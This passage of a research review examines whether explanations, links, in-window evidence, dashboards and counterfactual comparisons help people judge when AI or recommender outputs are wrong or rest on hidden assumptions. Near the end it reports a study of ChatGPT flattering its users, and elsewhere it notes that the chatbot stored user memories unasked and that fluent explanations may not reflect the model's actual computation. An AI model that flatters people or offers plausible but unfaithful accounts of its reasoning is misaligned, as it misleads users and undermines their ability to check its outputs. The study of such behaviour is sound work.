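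Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers measured the first two models' confidence using the probabilities those models assigned to the answer options. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

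The study compares people and models in two ways. The first is calibration, or whether answers rated 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. The researchers sorted the ratings into bins $B_m$ and averaged the errors:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{N}\left|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\right|,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers, and conf and acc are the average confidence and the share correct in each bin. If someone rates 100 answers at 90% and 60 are right, and rates another 100 at 50% and 50 are right, her error is $0.5\times0.3+0.5\times0=0.15$. People's errors were much larger than the models' in all three experiments. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident.

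Some of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so GPT-3.5 answered only 55% correctly and PaLM2 50%. People used to chatbots being right more often would overestimate them here, even if their expectations were accurate for everyday questions.

The second comparison avoids this problem, because it asks only whether right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. The measure is the AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5:

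| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information in the models' probabilities. The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the paper's formula gives no credit when a right and a wrong answer receive the same rating, and people who use round numbers will produce many ties. All three models are also old, and newer ones may word their answers differently.

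In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. Longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When the researchers then analyzed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. They did not test a system that adjusts its wording as it answers.

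Better-matched wording still didn't improve participants' answers to the multiple-choice questions. They went along with the model in 82% of responses. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Participants who correctly doubted an answer usually didn't know enough about the subject to find a better one.

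## Whether explanations and controls help users

Most people can't rerun a model many times or read its activations, so designers offer them on-screen aids such as reasons, links, dashboards and sliders. An aid helps if people who have used it get better at predicting or detecting when an output rests on an assumption. Many trials instead measure whether people like or trust the system more. But an aid that raised trust in good and bad answers equally would leave users no better at telling them apart.

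Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), separates three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the computation behind the output, plausible if people find it understandable, and useful if it helps them reach their goal. A fluent explanation can be plausible even if it describes a computation the model never performed.

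### Explanations that make people worse at predicting

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on vision models, used nearly this test. Participants studied images alongside an image classifier's predictions, then had to predict its decisions. While studying, some saw explanations, some saw none, and others saw maps of whatever was visually striking in each image, which contained no information about the classifier. People who saw these maps predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people who saw no explanation.

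Accurate information can mislead people too. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) showed people a discriminatory model's decisions about bar exam candidates. One group saw only basic facts about the model, the candidate's profile and the decision, while others also saw extras such as accuracy statistics. The study concluded that these extras, the "trust junk" of the title, led to unjustified support for the model. Accuracy is a poor measure of discrimination, since a model that is right about all 90 candidates from one group and wrong about all 10 from another is still 90% accurate.

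### Reasons, links and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight hard trivia questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta that was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference |
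|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

The first difference is negative because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. The rise was larger for right answers, but not significantly. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful aid should.

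Product teams may still have a reason to add explanations. When Theta was right half the time, people answered 52.6% of questions correctly with only links and 51.5% with links and an explanation. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people reacted the same way, those figures would be about 69% and 74%. A company that measured only final accuracy would then include the explanation, even though it makes users worse at catching Theta's errors.

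Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Careful people may click more, so the links may not account for the whole gap. The links were also real and relevant, which isn't true of every chatbot's citations.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. The contradictions arose naturally, so other differences between the questions may also have contributed to this gap.

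These findings concern whether people can detect a wrong answer, but an answer that rests on an assumption may be right. The links couldn't show where Theta's answers came from, because the researchers had taken the explanations from ChatGPT and the links from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. In a preliminary study with ChatGPT, nine of 16 participants thought its explanations described, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers.

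### Evidence in the same window

If people rarely follow links, a designer can put the documents next to the answer. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Show me the evidence* with 208 people and an AI fact-checker. The experiment also forms a chapter of Sun's thesis. Each participant saw eight claims, for example that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. The system gave a verdict and a certainty score, and two boxes opened to show the documents it had used. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

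One group also read reasons for the verdict, and another read reasons for the system's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. A third group read only a restatement of the verdict and score.

| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for the certainty score | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
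| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

The kind of explanation did not significantly change how often people used the verdicts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. People rated the written explanations as more helpful than the bare restatement, which illustrates why ratings are a poor substitute for the test. People given written explanations also opened fewer documents.

Warren and colleagues conclude that access to the evidence let participants evaluate the verdicts successfully. That is plausible, since participants reported using the evidence in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how participants would have done without it. The certainty score may also have helped, because participants used 63% of the verdicts with high scores and 47% of those with low scores.

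Placing evidence in the window seems to get people to read it. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas those in the trivia experiment clicked a link for only 26% of the answers that had links. The tasks differed, though, and checking claims was the purpose of the document task. Participants there could not see the names of the sources, and some took the presence of statistics as a sign of a respectable source, which is an unreliable assumption.

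Participants who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the evidence. Both correlations were small (0.26 and −0.29), but they are another reason not to treat higher trust as a success.

### Displaying what a chatbot assumes about its user

TalkTuner, a prototype from *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), tries to show users what a chatbot has assumed about them, which documents can't do. It uses probes to estimate how the open model LLaMa2Chat-13B represents the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. A panel beside the chat displays each estimate with a confidence figure. The user can set an attribute, such as gender to male, and the program changes the model's internal activity to match and generates the answer again.

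Nineteen people, mostly from science or technology, used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education averaged 78% accuracy. Over all turns, they were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%). Even a wrong estimate could help explain an answer. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the panel showed that the model had classified him as a woman.

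Nearly half of the participants found biased answers, and many used the controls to look for them. One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, then lowered the socioeconomic setting and got an eight-day trip. A woman got better answers after setting her gender to male. These participants found assumptions the model made about them without access to its code, as the test requires.

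However, the study didn't measure how many biased answers the same people would have spotted without the panel. Regenerating an answer can also change it by chance, so confirming the Maldives result would require several itineraries at each setting. And fixing an attribute makes the model treat it as certain, so the new answer shows the effect of an extreme assumption, which may differ from the effect of the model's own weaker guess.

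Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, built a related display that predicts a chatbot's own personality. For each trait, such as empathy, they had the small open model Llama-3.2-3B write 400 responses, half under instructions to show the trait and half under instructions to show its opposite. They kept the responses that fitted their instructions, averaged the model's activity over each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction $b$. When a user writes new instructions for a chatbot, the program records the activity $a$ at their last token and computes

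$$s=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert}.$$

A high score predicts that the chatbot will show the trait. A circular diagram displays the scores after rescaling them to a common range.

Eighty people wrote instructions for an emotional support chatbot and predicted its traits, and 42 of them then saw the diagram. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. For example, people expected more honesty and less seriousness than the scores indicated. But the scores are themselves predictions, and the score for making things up was weak, so some of the mismatch may come from errors in the scores.

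People who saw the diagram rated it 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they didn't revise their instructions more often than people who didn't see it, or feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. Karny and colleagues never asked them to predict the traits again, so we can't tell from the trial whether the diagram taught them anything.

The evidence that the diagram raised trust is also weak. The diagram group trusted its chatbots more at the end (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), and the researchers attribute this to the diagram. But that group had already reported somewhat more trust before seeing the diagram, and the change in trust didn't differ significantly between the groups.

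Commercial chatbots also store facts about their users. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined ChatGPT data from 1,057 users in four countries of the Global South and found that the system had created more than 95% of its stored memories without the user asking. The marketing presents memory as transparent and under the user's control. A list of memories could serve as a simple dashboard, but only for users who know there is something to check. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their past conversations. It asked how they felt about the inferences and who should have access to them, but not whether seeing them helped people recognise assumptions in later answers.

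### Listing the decisions in generated code

Assumptions in computer code are easier to verify than assumptions about a person, because anyone can run the code. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, counts something as an implicit assumption if the request doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and another choice would also have satisfied the request but made the program behave differently.

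In Wu's main example, a developer asks for a login system that "checks credentials and returns a session token". The generated code protects passwords with MD5, a method that is no longer secure, and keeps its record of who is logged in only in temporary memory. The request mentioned neither choice. Wu sorts such decisions into six categories:

| Category | Example of an unstated decision | Share of tasks |
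|---|---|---|
| Input validation | Whether a list can be empty | 86% |
| Error policy | Whether a failure stops the program or returns an empty result | 81% |
| Performance | Whether to use more memory to save time | 76% |
| Data format | Whether to return two numbers or their positions in a list | 75% |
| Persistence | Whether to store data in memory or in a database | 4% |
| Security | How to protect passwords | 3% |

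AssumptionMiner has a language model read the request and the code, list each unrequested decision, and name alternatives. It then links every decision to the lines of code that implement it. If the developer picks an alternative, the program rewrites only those lines.

Wu tested it on 180 programming tasks, in which GPT-4o had identified 676 assumptions. Two developers reviewed 111 of these assumptions and agreed that 110 were valid. The best combination of open models scored 0.816 on F1, which combines the share of listed assumptions that are correct with the share of known assumptions that are listed. But a listed assumption counted as correct if it merely belonged to the right category. Based on the shares in the table, a program that listed one assumption from each of the four common categories for every task, without reading any code, would score about 0.82.

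The combination scored 0.66 on the stricter measure, which is more informative because it requires the tool to identify the same decision as the reference list. About a third of the decisions the tool listed weren't in the reference list, and it missed about a third of those that were. A developer who saw no security warning therefore couldn't conclude that the code contained no risky security decision.

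When revising a decision, AssumptionMiner changed the code by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete rewrite). The average was 0.31 when a model edited the whole program and 0.55 when it started again. But only 83% of AssumptionMiner's revised programs compiled, while all of the others did. The failures often occurred because changing one decision broke code that depended on another.

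These evaluations all ran offline, without developers using the tool, so they don't show whether a list of assumptions helps anyone catch a bad one. But the listed assumptions are easier to test than a chatbot's account of its reasons. For example, if one assumption is that the code returns an empty result on failure, a developer can make the code fail and check what it returns.

### Seeing another person's recommendations

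*Interactive Counterfactual Exploration of Algorithmic Harms in Recommender Systems* (Ahn, Wolter and colleagues, 2024) describes a dashboard built around the question "what if I were another user?" A woman can ask what films she would get if she were a man. The program finds a real man in the MovieLens data with similar genre tastes and shows her his recommendations.

The dashboard also charts how far the mix of genres in a user's recommendations differs from the mix in her history. This *miscalibration* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, like the persuasion score for language models. For someone who watched 70% drama and 30% comedy but gets 90% drama and 10% comedy, it is 0.15. A separate stereotyping score measures whether her recommendations are closer to the average user's than her own tastes are, which makes it a direct but rough measure of an assumption overriding a signal.

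The "if I were a man" comparison is easy to misread. The recommender in the demonstration learns from which films people rated highly and doesn't use gender as an input, so changing the gender label alone wouldn't change its list. Any difference between the woman's list and the man's comes from what each watched. Ahn and colleagues interviewed eight people before building the tool, and none knew that recommenders can stereotype users. The scenarios of people using the dashboard are invented, so they don't show whether users would read the comparison correctly.

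In *From Knots to Knobs*, Spišák, Peška and colleagues (2026) propose a control panel for recommenders. They insert a sparse autoencoder into a recommender and use information about the items to label its features, which become knobs such as "love stories" or "David Lynch". Turning up a knob shifts the list toward that concept. The results they list are technical: the recommender can keep its accuracy, many features match recognisable concepts, and the knobs steer the recommendations.

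In principle, a viewer could also run a simple removal test by turning a knob down to see which films disappear. This would work only if the knob's label were accurate, but the film features described earlier matched drama and crime only loosely. Spišák and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people accept recommendations more readily when they have some control. Acceptance, like trust, is different from understanding why an item appeared.

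A platform could instead explain its choice by comparison. *Comparative Explanations for Recommendation* (Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in a set of research directions. A listener asks why a music service recommended one song by her favourite band and not another. The service replies that 85% of listeners with similar tastes had played the first song and only 10% had played the second. She would learn from this that the choice depended on assuming she resembles those listeners.

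An ordinary "why am I seeing this?" notice gives a reason for a recommendation but doesn't show whether the item would have been recommended without it, so the notice can be accurate and still mislead. In the earlier example of model C, the notice "because you watched this director's films" would be right that the viewer's history raised the film's score, but the film would have been on her list anyway. An auditor can check such a notice by removing the director's films from the history and seeing whether the film is still recommended. Removing items that the notice doesn't mention would test whether it leaves out other reasons.

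### When a comparison helps

Some people compare a chatbot's answers without any special tool. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), ChatGPT users described how they caught the chatbot flattering them. One posed as a different person. Others noticed that its answer changed with the framing of a question, or checked its answers against books, search results and other chatbots.

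Comparisons like these show people what the output would have been otherwise, which explanations usually leave out. FeedVis showed Facebook users the posts their feeds had hidden, and some discovered that they had misjudged their friends. But the evidence for comparisons comes mostly from small studies and personal accounts without a control group. The evidence that explanations can mislead is stronger, because it includes controlled experiments in which people accepted more wrong answers or were worse at predicting a model's behavior.

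The more successful aids gave people something that could contradict the output, such as a source, a document or a second answer. The aids that failed mostly added material that supported the output or merely looked informative. Placement also seems to matter, since people opened documents in the same window far more often than they followed links.

A dashboard like TalkTuner could make its comparisons more reliable by showing five answers at each of two settings, so that a user could see whether, for example, the suggested trips are consistently shorter at the lower income setting. Researchers could then have one group practise with the dashboard and another use an ordinary chat window, before showing both groups new answers without the dashboard and asking which ones depended on an assumption about the user. If the dashboard group did better, that would suggest that practising with it helps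 people recognise such assumptions on their own.
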